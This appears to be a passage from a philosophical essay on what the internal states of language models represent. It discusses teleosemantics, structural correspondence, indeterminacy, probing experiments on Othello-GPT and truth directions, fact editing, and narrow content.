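It is harder to say whether V's function concerns words or the world. If cats had barked but everyone had written that they purred, V would have lowered the loss just as much, because the loss depends directly only on what people write. But people write that cats purr because cats do purr, and a network might predict their sentences *by* keeping track of cats. Goldstein and Levinstein make this point about physics textbooks, whose next word is easier to predict with some grasp of physics. Hearts help animals survive by pumping blood, and nobody infers that survival is their only function. Similarly, pretraining a network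 to predict words doesn't show that V's function concerns only words. Both cats and text about cats remain candidates for what V represents, much as the toad's history leaves both food and small dark things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that fine-tuning for factual accuracy may give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. But if all the human raters shared a false belief about cats, training would favour the false answer, so the function might instead be to track what raters think, even though most people who ask a chatbot about cats presumably want the truth. If the score came from a robot's success in finding cats, it wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion in this way.

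### Swampman

If history fixes content, the states of a system without a history should have no content. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original, but neither evolution nor learning produced his brain. On the classical versions of teleosemantics, his internal states represent nothing.

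Landau and Keren use the Swampman case to ask whether artificial systems, which did not evolve, could have content. They favour Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics, in which learning and design, as well as evolution, can give a state its function. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that Swampman acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Landau and Keren conclude that a lack of biological evolution need not prevent a language model from representing things.

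Training gives an ordinary language model a history, so it isn't a Swampman. A closer parallel would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. A model run from this file would answer questions about cats as well as the trained model does. On Shea's account, its states would have no settled content at first, and conversations with users might not give them any, since ordinary use doesn't change the weights. This is hard to accept for anyone who agreed with Søgaard that a training run can't create understanding if it changes no weights. But nobody will come across such a file, so a teleosemanticist can accept the odd result with little effect on what they say about actual models.

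### Structural correspondence

A map doesn't need a causal history to be accurate. It can fit a city because the distances between its marks match the distances between buildings. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states. A relation R among internal states corresponds to a relation S among things when there is a mapping $f$ such that

$$R(a,b) \text{ holds if and only if } S(f(a), f(b)) \text{ holds}$$

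for all the states in question. The two relations can be of quite different kinds. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active in one location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to excite each other strongly, so excitation corresponds to nearness.

A single direction in activation space can have structure of this kind. In work that Williams discusses, Gurnee and Tegmark found that position along certain directions corresponds roughly to the date of an event named in the prompt. Suppose that positions A, B and C, in that order, correspond to the signing of Magna Carta, the French Revolution and the first Moon landing, so that "further along" corresponds to "later than". Another mapping preserves the structure equally well.

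| Internal state | Ordinary mapping | Permuted mapping |
|---|---|---|
| A (least far along) | Magna Carta | French Revolution |
| B | French Revolution | Moon landing |
| C (furthest along) | Moon landing | Magna Carta |

The permuted mapping fails if "further along" has to correspond to "later than", because Magna Carta wasn't later than the Moon landing. But we can define a new relation, *later\**, which holds in exactly three cases: the Moon landing is later\* than the French Revolution, and Magna Carta is later\* than both. This matches the order of A, B and C, since B is further along than A, and C is further along than both. Every structural fact about A, B and C therefore fits both mappings. The same method works for any three objects. The mathematician Max Newman made essentially this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928, and Hilary Putnam later used permutations to argue that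 the truth of all our sentences would not settle what our words refer to.

One might object that later\* is an artificial relation and that content should involve natural ones. This is a reasonable constraint, but it goes beyond structure, and it may exclude too much. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that many ordinary words might themselves need "grue-like" definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental to reality. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue.)

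Some permutations don't require an artificial relation. Suppose that a network has vectors for north, east, south and west, with a cosine similarity of 0 between neighbours and −1 between opposites. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the four vectors, 8 preserve every similarity, including the one that turns the whole compass by 90 degrees. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After a few examples, the model could answer for directions that the examples had left out, even when the researchers had rotated the grids away from the usual directions. This suggests that the model had a structure for directions and that the examples linked that structure to the grid.

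Most defenders of structural theories agree that correspondence isn't enough. As Williams explains, they also require the system to *exploit* the correspondence. It must use the internal structure to perform some task, and its success must depend on how closely that structure resembles the relevant part of the world. In models of route-planning, for instance, the rat's brain uses the connections between place cells to find the shortest path to a goal. A coincidental match with three teaspoons doesn't explain any success of this kind.

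Requiring that a model exploit a correspondence doesn't settle whether it represents the world or text. Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arrange colour terms with a standard three-dimensional scheme for colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Williams warns that such a match could be a by-product, because the arrangement might correspond to patterns in how people use colour words, which might in turn correspond to colours. If the patterns in language explain the model's success, the model may represent only those patterns. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* adds that "dragon" occupies nearly the same place in English and Portuguese word vectors, close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", even though there are no dragons for either to correspond to.

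Similar doubts apply to claims about convergence between models. Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" after finding that the larger and better models are, the more they place the same pairs of inputs close together. They suggested that the models were approaching the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that a shared arrangement doesn't show what any state in it represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who proved that chance matches become more common as models grow, and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the related point that models with different architectures could have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

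Not every structural comparison is trivial in Newman's sense. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) reports that word vectors in larger and better models are more similar in structure to human brain responses, and denies that Newman's objection applies to this result. The denial is plausible, because researchers measured the brain responses and couldn't define them to suit the model. But a match between a model and a brain doesn't determine what the states of either are about.

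### An attempt to measure ambiguity

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, argues that relations inside a network can remove ambiguity about content. Writing about consciousness, he reasons that if brain states alone determine what a person experiences, they must represent it unambiguously. The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it, but a brain state in which someone sees a red square couldn't equally be an experience of a green triangle.

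He defines the ambiguity of a representation $R$ as the conditional entropy of its possible interpretations $I$:

$$H(I \mid R) = -\sum_{r,i} p(r,i)\,\log_2 p(i \mid r)$$

If $R$ leaves ten interpretations equally likely, its ambiguity is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If it leaves only one, its ambiguity is zero.

To test the idea, Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one per digit, and each unit had 50 weights connecting it to the layer below. He shuffled the units and tried to work out which digit each one represented from the similarities between their weights. He made a reference table by averaging the similarities in five networks where he knew the order. He then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the shuffled units and chose the one whose similarities were closest to those in the table. Guessing would identify 10% of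 the units correctly on average.

| Training | Units identified |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 12% |
| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout | 100% |

Dropout switches off some units at random during training, in this case 20% of those in the hidden layers. Networks trained with and without it were almost equally good at recognising digits, so accuracy is a poor guide to how ambiguous a network's geometry is. Lässig's method also worked across networks with different hidden layers. When he used only two of the ten output units, however, its success fell to chance, because a pair has only one similarity, which is the same whichever unit comes first.

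This answers part of the permutation argument, because in the dropout networks no other order of the units fits the reference nearly as well. Their geometry therefore lacks the symmetry that lets a compass turn unnoticed. It doesn't answer Newman's objection. Lässig labelled the reference table using his knowledge of how he had trained the five networks. If someone swapped the labels "3" and "8" in that table, every shuffled network would match it as closely as before, and the method would identify each 3 unit as an 8, because the similarities between the units don't favour the original labels over the swapped ones.

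Lässig expects the objection that his method relies on an outside decoder. He replies that it discovers structure in the networks, whereas a format like JPEG imposes a convention. His reply holds for the geometry but not for the labels. He also acknowledges that he measured $H(I \mid R, C)$, where the context $C$ includes the kind of network and the data set, but considers this a practical limitation. A trained classifier identified from the output weights, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or clothing, so a universal decoder might one day infer the context too. But that classifier also learned from networks whose data sets Lässig already knew.

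Estimating the entropy requires examples for which someone knows the right interpretation. The entropy therefore measures how ignorant a well-informed observer would still be of the right interpretation, assuming there is one. The interpretations also come from a fixed list of ten digits, so we couldn't tell from a score of zero whether a unit represents the numeral 3 or whatever the people who labelled the data called a "3".

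### Use and translation

Information concerns what causes a state, but one can also look at the state's effects. On the version of this approach that Chalmers describes, V represents X roughly when V drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. If strengthening V makes a model talk about cats, this is some evidence that V represents cats. *Inferential-role* theories focus on effects on reasoning. On these theories, V represents cats if it leads the system to conclude that something is an animal and probably has whiskers.

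This is an advantage over the theories that couldn't separate cats from the token "cat". A system that concludes from V that something has whiskers, rather than that it has three letters, is treating V as a sign of an animal. Use alone, however, can't distinguish what the twins in Putnam's thought experiment are thinking about, because they reason identically about different liquids. W. V. Quine's argument for the *indeterminacy of translation* goes further, because its rival contents arise within a single environment.

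Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, since a rabbit is present exactly when undetached parts of one are. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the *same* gavagai wouldn't settle the matter, because the expression the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same animal as", and the answers would then fit both translations. Quine concluded that no fact makes one of these translations correct and the other wrong.

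For V, the rival interpretation would be "undetached cat part". The inference from "there is a cat" to "there is an animal" then becomes an inference from cat parts to animal parts. Changing the meaning of any one state alone would make some inferences worse, but if we reinterpret the network's other states to match, every inference remains as good as it was.

Chalmers thinks that use theories often leave such indeterminacies, and that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts like addition or democracy. Many philosophers therefore combine the two. The combination rules out the permuted mapping of historical events, because text about Magna Carta produces position A and not C. It can't rule out that V represents undetached cat parts, because they are present whenever cats are, so nothing carries information about one without the other. Someone who believes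 that V definitely represents cats has to appeal to something else, such as a preference for whole objects over their parts.

Use also depends on how one describes the task. Baker and colleagues discuss a brain area that responds to faces and, we can suppose, responds equally to electrical outlets that look like faces. The response to an outlet is an error if the area's task is to identify other people, but not if its task is to pick out face-like patterns. They add that asking only whether information is usable for some task doesn't settle which description of the task is right.

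### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan doubts that anything in the system has to settle what a state represents. In *How to think about mental content* (2014), she lists candidates for what a frog's visual state represents, including a fly, food, either a fly or a BB pellet, a fly stage and an undetached fly part. She calls the search for the one correct answer "something of a fool's errand".

Egan bases her argument on how scientists explain vision. In David Marr's theory, a device early in the visual system takes in light intensities and computes a mathematical function of them, which smooths the image and picks out sharp changes. That description would be true of the device in any environment, or even if it were part of a system for hearing. Egan calls this the theory's *mathematical content*. To explain how the device helps an animal see, the theorist adds that sharp changes in intensity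 usually occur at the boundaries of objects, and may then say for convenience that the device represents edges. Egan calls this *cognitive content* an "intentional gloss", which connects the theory to the ability the theorist set out to explain.

Egan illustrates this with a device called Visua, which tracks edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical device tracks shadows, which helps animals there to see. A textbook writer preparing a new edition on Visua for both planets can't say that the device represents edges, or that it represents shadows, so he invents the word "edgedow" to cover both. Sales on Earth fall, because readers need an appendix to find out how edgedows help anyone see an edge. "Edgedow" is less useful than "edge" to readers on Earth, but from a naturalistic point of view it is just as correct.

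In the mathematical description of V, the network computes $v \cdot h$ and passes the result on. It may be best to say that V represents cats as the topic when explaining how the model predicts text, and that V represents cats when explaining how it gives good advice about a sick cat. On Egan's view, these two descriptions don't compete, and neither is the content that V has apart from anyone's purposes. She still requires that the network use V in a way that contributes to the ability being explained, so "teaspoon" would be a bad gloss for either purpose. V can also misrepresent, but only relative to a task.

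On this view, the facts about the computation, its causes and its history don't determine a single content by themselves, but an interpreter's purpose can make one content the right one to ascribe. If two researchers agreed on all those facts but gave V different contents, there would be no further fact for them to discover. Each entry in Chalmers's thought log would then need to include what it was meant to explain.

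It is less clear how far the view extends. A theorist's purposes are themselves mental states with content, and if their content also depended on some interpreter's purposes, the same question would arise about that interpreter. Egan's claims concern the states that computational theories describe. She thinks these theories should eventually explain the human mind's own power to represent things, and would fail if they assumed it. Terence Horgan and George Graham hold that conscious experiences have determinate content by their nature and anchor the content of everything else in the mind. Egan replies that cognitive scientists look at behaviour, environment and patterns of error, and that experience would supply too few anchors to settle the rest. Even if Horgan and Graham are right about people, their proposal would give V a determinate content only if the network had experiences.

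## What experiments on internal states show about their content

Experiments can rule out some of the contents that a theory leaves open. If V responds to a paragraph about a tabby that never uses the word "cat", for example, V doesn't represent the token "cat". But we first need to know what an experiment has to show before anyone can say that a state represents a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions, drawn from what philosophers of cognitive science widely accept:

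1. *Information*: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

In one of Harding's examples, a model that judges grammar wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to work, the model must have a state that carries information about parts of speech, it must use that state to judge grammar, and the state must be able to be wrong about "waltzes". Harding calls these three conditions building blocks for a theory of representation, because philosophers will fill in the details differently.

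### Testing the three conditions

Information is the easiest condition to test. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations, the information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

which is how much uncertainty about the property goes away once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a good enough probe guarantees that the activations carry a lot of information.

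It is easy for a network's internal states to pass the test of whether a probe can recover a property from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a network's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence, so the sentence itself would pass if the test measured information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could recover a linguistic property even from models trained on tasks where that property was no help.

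Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score $R_H^2$ with a floor $\rho_O^2$, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling $\rho_I^2$, which is the most that the full input could predict:

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

A score of 0.6 covers half of the available range if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, but all of it if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6. Garg reanalysed four influential studies, including ones on Othello and on truth, and found that the text alone largely explains some of their claims, but that other claims hold up.

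Harding proposes testing whether a model uses the information in an activation by reducing that information and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, Harding requires the intervention to reduce what every plausible probe can extract, and suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than they need to be. The test is also difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties, so an intervention on one may disturb others.

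The condition on misrepresentation is more controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that we don't need it to tell whether a state is a representation. That may be right, but to decide *what* the state represents, we have to know which responses are mistakes. If V's response to foxes isn't a mistake, V may represent "cat or fox".

### Othello

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model received only a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, without the rules or the state of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.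 Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which rely on weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. On a network with random weights, the error rate for the same kind of probe never fell below 25%, so the probe's own computation can't fully explain the 1.7% result.

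To test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These results are good evidence that the model uses the information, and they also bear on misrepresentation, because the altered states led the model to predict moves that suited the wrong board.

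A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe works very well if it classifies discs as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent).

| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing each square's most common state at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
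| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. A linear probe can't compute this combination because it only takes a weighted sum, but a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer can. So if the network separately stores whose turn it is and whether each disc belongs to the player to move, a nonlinear probe can compute the colours even though nothing in the network marks a disc as black.

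*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the network "actually encodes" squares relative to the current player, not by colour. The probe scores alone don't establish this, because they show that the activations carry information about both ownership and colour. Harding's preference for linear probes would favour ownership, but she treats it as a working assumption. Nanda and colleagues are also cautious, and ask whether a hypothetical neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects represents distance nonlinearly or distance squared linearly.

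The interventions provide better evidence. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the probe's direction $p$ to the activations $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The same direction has to work whether Black or White is to move, so the later layers seem to use it as a sign of ownership. If they used it as a sign of the colour black, changing it would have the wrong effect on every second move. The experiment therefore rules out "black" as the content of this direction, as well as showing which description suits a linear probe.

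The evidence doesn't rule out the content "black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered moves", which is how Nanda and colleagues defined "mine" when they labelled their data. This definition matches ownership only while the players alternate. In Othello, a player who has no legal move must pass, and after one pass the two no longer match. Games with a pass could therefore distinguish between these contents, even though one sounds as artificial as "grue".

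Later work has extended these results to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe for ownership succeeds even in a network with one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its model of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also says the network has learned a hidden model of the game.

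That account is too simple for the second half of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it did the whole board, perhaps because a nearly full board allows shortcuts. Intervening on the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use that representation alongside a simpler method.

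*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a bigger doubt about how broadly models use their representations of the board. The researchers fine-tuned models on small amounts of data from new tasks and checked whether their extrapolations respected the state of the board. Models that made legal moves nearly 100% of the time did not rely on the board in the new tasks. This doesn't conflict with the intervention results, because Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. An internal state can represent the board for predicting legal moves without being available for anything else, but it is then much narrower than a player's knowledge of the position.

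### Truth

Truth is harder to test than the state of a game, because no program can supply the correct label for every sentence. In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether with a method called *contrast-consistent search*. They took pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained a probe to give the two members of each pair probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. For a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, the loss is

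$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all the pairs. The probe was often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. On GPT-J, the only model they tested with the design that chatbots now use, it reached just 62.1%.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements about science and companies. The loss was very low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, which is about chance. Most of the probes had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for negated ones, although about half of each group were true. This happened even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the two groups to hide the difference in grammar, as Burns and colleagues recommended.

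This can happen because the loss function is zero whenever one member of each pair gets a 1 and the other gets a 0, no matter which. For 20 pairs there are more than a million ways to assign these values, and only two of them, the correct one and its exact reverse, sort the statements by truth. Farquhar and colleagues concluded more generally that features other than truth can satisfy the method's objective. Burns and colleagues in effect relied on truth being the easiest such feature to find in the activations.

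Requiring stricter logical consistency wouldn't solve the problem. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe could give $x^+$ the probability that it is true *and commonly believed*, and give $x^-$ the probability that $x^+$ is false or not commonly believed. These probabilities add up to 1 because the second proposition is the negation of the first.

Training on labelled statements avoids this problem but has its own. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, then added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracies across the three late layers they examined.

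| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training with some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included the unnegated version of every test statement, as well as negated statements about the other topic. The probes still did poorly, so they had probably learned something other than truth that correlates with it in ordinary statements.

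More recent truth probes do better, at least on simple facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examines linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. It scores each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, it scored about 0 on negated statements, ranking false ones above true ones. From the middle layers onwards, it did well on both kinds of statement.

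To explain this, the researchers compared a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not" with a general direction that tracks truth either way. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction accounted for much more than the reversing one. This suggests that the network takes several layers to compute how a negation affects the truth of a statement. This delay doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they looked only at the last few layers of a 60-layer model. The difference may come from their older model, their more flexible probes or their more varied statements.

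Even the newer probes become unreliable when checking a statement takes several steps, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". The same paper cites 2025 work by Bao and colleagues, who found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to broad sets of quiz questions.

### True, widely asserted, or what this speaker would say

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties other than truth that a truth probe might have found, such as being true and easy to verify online, being commonly believed, or being believed by a particular person. All of these can match the labels in a data set of familiar facts. The table compares truth with two alternatives, assuming the speaker is an astronomer in a medieval story who is good at sums.

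| Statement | True? | Widely asserted today? | What this speaker would say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | No | No | Yes |
| Humans have exactly five senses | No | Yes | Yes |
| (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Yes | No | Yes |

A direction that marks truth should match the first column in every setting. Statements like the last two would separate truth from what people widely assert, but only if the test set includes them with the right labels. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the claim that humans have five senses, labelled as true. A probe for what textbooks say would be scored as correct on this item, while a probe for truth might be scored as wrong.

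Arithmetic provides many true statements that hardly anyone has written down. Ideally, a direction learned from facts about cities would also separate true sums from false ones. Its failure on longer sums may mean that it tracks agreement with familiar text, or that the model got the sums wrong, in which case even a perfect truth direction would misclassify them. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing only sums that the model can reliably do.

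Researchers can vary the surrounding text to separate truth from what a speaker would say. Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. If a false premise leads the probe to classify a false statement as true, the probe's direction may represent something like "true according to this text". Asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changed the geometry of the truth directions and could help probes generalise across factual tasks. The state that a probe finds without this instruction may therefore differ from the one that guides the model's answer when someone asks for the truth.

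Truth probes also have to meet the condition on use. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate verdicts that play no part in what the model does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore makes both accuracy and use conditions on belief. Marks and Tegmark first found which activations affected the model's output and then probed those. This helps, but an activation can affect the output through information other than what the probe detects.

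### Tracing and editing facts

Causal tracing starts from use. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They run it again with noise added to the vectors for the tower's name, which makes "Paris" much less likely. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, and measure how far this brings the answer back:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Paris})$$

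A large effect shows that the activation carries something the model uses to produce "Paris", but this needn't be the information that the tower is in Paris. The noise mainly hides which building the sentence is about, so an activation that represented only the tower's identity could restore the answer if later layers supplied the city. The activation could also merely make the word "Paris" more likely.

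Editing the weights helps to rule out this last possibility. Meng and colleagues' edit to GPT-J also changed the model's travel advice, which a bare association between the tower's name and the word "Rome" wouldn't easily explain.

The edit does not work in reverse, which is evidence against a richer content. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome contains the Eiffel Tower" are true in the same possible worlds, so they have the same content if propositions are sets of possible worlds. A general belief with that content would affect how the model handles both sentences, but the edit apparently changed only what the model retrieves when the tower is the topic. People's memories also work better in one direction than the other. Someone who can name the capital of every country may be slow to name the country when given its capital. But people can usually make the connection when someone points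 it out, and it would be useful to test whether an edited model can too.

Paraphrase provides a similar test. If an edit changes the model's answer to one wording of a question but not to another with the same meaning, it has changed how the model responds to certain words. An edit that holds across many wordings is stronger evidence that what the model represents about the tower has changed. Neither result would show whether the state represents where the tower is or where people write that it is, because good travel advice would be the same either way.

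### Rival contents that no internal test can exclude

To separate two candidate contents, researchers need a case in which only one holds, and they need to know which one. Negated statements provided such a case for "true" and "true and contains no negation". A case that separates "true" from "believed by whoever labelled the data" is harder to find, since people don't knowingly label a statement as true when they think it false. But the difficulty is only that researchers don't know which labels are wrong. Someone who later discovered mistakes in the labels could check whether the probe's outputs had matched the truth or the labellers' beliefs.

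For "cat" and "undetached cat part", there is no such case to discover, so Harding's tests give the same result for both.

Othello is another example. If we rotate the board by 180 degrees, square A4 becomes H5, but the starting position looks the same and every legal game becomes another legal game. We could therefore swap the labels of the probes for A4 and H5, do the same for every other pair of squares, and get equally good scores and intervention results. The original labels are correct because Li and colleagues decided which token would stand for which square, and no one could discover that decision by examining the network.

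The same point applies to the whole game, as it did to water on Twin Earth. Suppose programmers elsewhere simulate a 64-seat council in which a faction wins over any opponents seated between its own members. If the rules match those of Othello, the programmers could produce the same lists of moves, and a network trained on them in the same way would have the same weights. A probe for "mine" would be 99.6% accurate there too, but it would classify councillors instead of discs.

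Harding avoids this problem by stipulating the task and focusing on properties of the input, such as parts of speech. This is reasonable for explaining how a network makes its predictions, since the explanation is the same for both networks. But it leaves open whether the networks' states are about discs or councillors, which only facts about where the lists came from could decide.

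## Narrow content: why it was proposed and what it might be

The network trained on Othello and its twin trained on council meetings may represent different things, but they behave identically. Many philosophers who accept Putnam's and Burge's examples think that duplicates like these share a second kind of content, called narrow content, alongside the wide content that differs between them.

To test whether a content is narrow, we imagine exact duplicates of the system in other surroundings. The content is narrow if every possible duplicate has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the properties of a penny. A duplicate of a penny must have the same shape, but it needn't be in anyone's pocket. If $N(x)$ is the narrow content that a given state has in system $x$, then

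$$x \text{ and } y \text{ are duplicates} \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(y)$$

Oscar's belief that water is wet fails this test because his twin's belief is about XYZ. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne doubt that anything that passes the test is very useful as content.

The test depends on what counts as a duplicate. Justin Fisher imagined one species whose brains need a pulse of cosmic rays every hundredth of a second, and another whose brains work only without the pulses. Two individuals, one from each species, could have physically identical brains for a moment while one was driving and the other was playing the saxophone. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers accepts that copying a brain at an instant isn't enough. His duplicates must also have the same functional organisation, meaning that their parts depend on one another and on inputs in the same way. Neural networks need the same condition,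 because the same list of activations could occur in two models whose later layers use it differently. Two models are duplicates in this sense if they have the same weights, compute with them in the same way and are processing the same text, even if they run on different chips.

### The argument from causal powers

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, imagines that he and his twin are each standing beside a swimming pool with their trousers on fire. Each thinks that water puts out fires, and jumps in. One pool contains H₂O and the other XYZ, but the two jumps seem to have the same explanation. In 1987 Jerry Fodor argued from this sort of similarity to narrow content:

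1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour because of their contents.
2. A thing's causal powers are internal to it, so duplicates have the same ones.
3. Duplicates can differ in their wide contents.
4. So the contents that cause behaviour are narrow.

One reason to accept the second premise is that a person's surroundings can affect what they do only by first affecting their body. Another is that we compare causal powers by holding the surroundings fixed. An astronaut who lifts 100 kilograms on the Moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift that much on Earth. Similarly, Oscar gets H₂O when he turns on a tap and his twin gets XYZ, but in the same kitchen they would get the same liquid.

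Block adds an argument about how psychologists explain differences between people. Suppose half the passengers on a tour bus come from Earth and half from Twin Earth, and the two groups have no relevant differences in their genes or sensory stimulation. The Earth passengers prefer water to petrol as a drink, while the Twin Earth passengers have no attitudes to water. If this is a psychological difference, its source has had no effect on anyone's body, which Block considers a kind of action at a distance. But a difference between people doesn't have to affect their bodies. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth, even if nobody has told her, and this involves no mysterious causation.

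Burge rejects the second premise. He accepts that causation is local, but denies that this forces us to classify causes by their internal properties. We distinguish a heart from a similar organ that pumps waste by what each does in its normal surroundings, even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. Fodor later defended a weaker premise. He accepted that some external properties, such as being a planet, affect what a thing can do, but argued that wide content isn't one of them. By 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* also rejects Fodor's general claims about classification in science, though it says psychology will probably classify states by their internal properties anyway.

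The first premise is also open to doubt, especially for neural networks. Egan (*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, 1999) agrees with Fodor that computational theories classify states narrowly, but argues that they do so without using the states' contents. The twin networks behave alike because they carry out the same computation, and this explanation doesn't require them to have the same content. Explanations that give a system's reasons do mention contents, though, and the twins by their pools seem to have jumped for the same reason. This makes narrow content attractive but doesn't show that it exists.

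### Pierre and his two cities

Saul Kripke's example of Pierre provides a different argument, about rationality. Pierre grows up in France, where he hears about a city called Londres and comes to believe that, as he puts it, "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London and learns English from the people around him, without translating it into French. He finds the city ugly and says "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that Londres and London are the same place, and he still accepts everything he used to say in French.

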